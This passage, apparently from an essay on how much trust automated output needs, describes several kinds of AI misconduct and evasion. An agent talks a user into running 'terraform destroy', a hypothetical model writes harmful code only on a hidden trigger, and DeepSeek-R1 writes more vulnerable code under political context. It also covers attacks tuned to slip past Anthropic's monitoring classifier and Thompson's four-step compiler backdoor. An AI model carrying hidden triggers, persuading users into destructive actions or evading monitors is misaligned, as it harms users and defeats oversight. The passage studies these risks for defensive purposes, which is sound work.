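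| Inaccurate display | 89% |

At 70% accuracy, these figures imply an average stall rate of about 39%, which is higher than with no display. If the percentages stayed the same, a display would have to be right at least 83% of the time to avoid increasing stalls. The threshold was presumably higher for a command display and lower for a status display, but the combined figures don't show by how much.

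This is close to the test needed for the weak version. Comparable pilots received the same kind of wrong diagnosis in two formats, and it did more damage when presented as an instruction, which is what the weak version predicts. The nominal role can't explain the difference, because both displays officially only advised a pilot who was flying the aircraft. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only nine pilots. Also, a display that is wrong 30% of the time is much less reliable than most people would tolerate in practice.

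The experiment doesn't support the strong claim that format alone determines how much trust is required. Wrong information also did more harm when the icing conditions were unfamiliar, so the required trust depended on the pilot's experience as well as the format. Wrong status displays also caused harm, even though the pilots still had to choose the response.

The researchers' advice likewise depends on the situation. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, add that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond immediately, as in a stall, even at the risk of sometimes taking the wrong action. They would use a status display if a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time. An explanation is therefore more useful when people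 have time to read it and think before they act.

### Unchecked prose and unread proofs

Output that runs without inspection doesn't always need to be more reliable than prose. Some prose, such as a mushroom guide, needs to be almost perfectly reliable because people can't or don't check it. A chatbot that tells a patient in ordinary sentences to stop taking a drug could need as much trust as one that fills in the prescription.

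Explanations can even make a check worse. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether assertions about code were correct. An assertion is a statement about what code does that a computer can test, such as "the total is never negative". The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases. A poor explanation in ordinary language reduced the odds of a correct judgment by about 42% and made the programmers more confident.

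The effect on accuracy was only just statistically significant, so it may be smaller than it looks. But it fits what happened when Grigorev accepted the agent's argument that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner. A plausible argument for an action can reassure people for no good reason if it doesn't list the action's effects.

In the other direction, people can safely accept some runnable output without reading it, as mathematicians did with the 17 million lines of Lean.

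Court tests that look only at form have the same weakness. Format has no term of its own in the formula. It matters when it changes the catch rate, the size of the loss or the chance of stopping the effect in time. The pilots' displays probably changed the catch rate, and a command that runs in under a second changes the chance of stopping its effect in time.

### Faults that somebody plants on purpose

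Researchers planted the faults behind all the catch rates in the table, and Dissanayake and colleagues designed their silent defects to pass the compulsory tests. The researchers were measuring how well the checks work, whereas an attacker trying to get as many faults as possible past a check can choose the kinds it usually misses. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved 39% of the silent defects on average, which relaxes the demand on the agent by a factor of about 1.65. An attacker who knew the results would use only the kind of defect that one programmer in twelve resolved, and the factor would fall to 1.09 even though the programmers were just as careful.

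Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example in a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described planting a hidden fault in a compiler. It worked in four steps:

1. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the program that checks Unix passwords. When it compiled that program, it added code that also accepted a password Thompson knew. The source code of the password program stayed clean.
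2. Anyone reading the compiler's own source code would have noticed this change. So he added a second change, which recognised when the compiler was compiling a new copy of itself and inserted both changes into the copy.
3. He compiled the altered compiler and installed the result as the official version.
4. He removed both changes from the source code. From then on, the installed compiler put them back every time somebody used it to compile the clean source.

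No reader, however skilled, could now find the fault by reading the source code of either program. Thompson notes that such a fault would be called a bug if accidental and a Trojan horse if deliberate. The code could be identical in both cases, but only someone who planted the fault has a reason to hide it from inspection.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, that would rule out nearly all software. Programmers have since found that they can detect a corrupted compiler by rebuilding it with an unrelated compiler and comparing the results. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. Running a second proof checker written in another language offers similar protection.

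Anthropic has tested its classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on a set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

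The improvement on unseen attacks suggests Anthropic did more than fit the classifier to Apollo's examples. But a determined attacker would study the stronger classifier and try again, so the 93% catch rate applies only to those attacks on that version. Anthropic says the miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, where attacks are rarer and less malicious.

The rate of harmful output can also depend on background details that are irrelevant to the task. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, performed on 50 programming tasks with and without such details. Without them, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. With one politically sensitive background, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%.

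That was the highest figure among 121 combinations of background details, so chance probably inflated it. Another language model also did most of the grading. Still, several backgrounds made a statistically significant difference. A company that tested the model on neutral tasks and then used it in one of those settings would have underestimated *h*.

CrowdStrike found no evidence that anyone had trained the model to write bad code, and considers this unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow official political values may have given certain topics negative associations, which then affected the code it wrote. Ordinary wording can have a similar effect. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that particular parts of a request, and where they appear, significantly change how often open models write insecure code. Weaker code in one context is therefore poor evidence that someone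 caused the fault deliberately.

A deliberate fault could still look much the same from outside, and a tester who doesn't know what triggers it might never see it. If a model wrote a harmful script only when it recognised a particular company's files, a tester could see 3,000 clean runs elsewhere and learn nothing about the risk to that company. CrowdStrike recommends that companies test a coding assistant in the environment where they plan to use it. This would help them find accidental weaknesses and faults whose triggers occur there regularly, but not a fault triggered by a future date.

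Reducing the possible loss is more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the fault. A sandbox that blocks an agent's access to the customer database protects the database from both careless and malicious commands, unless an attacker can use a flaw in the sandbox to escape it.
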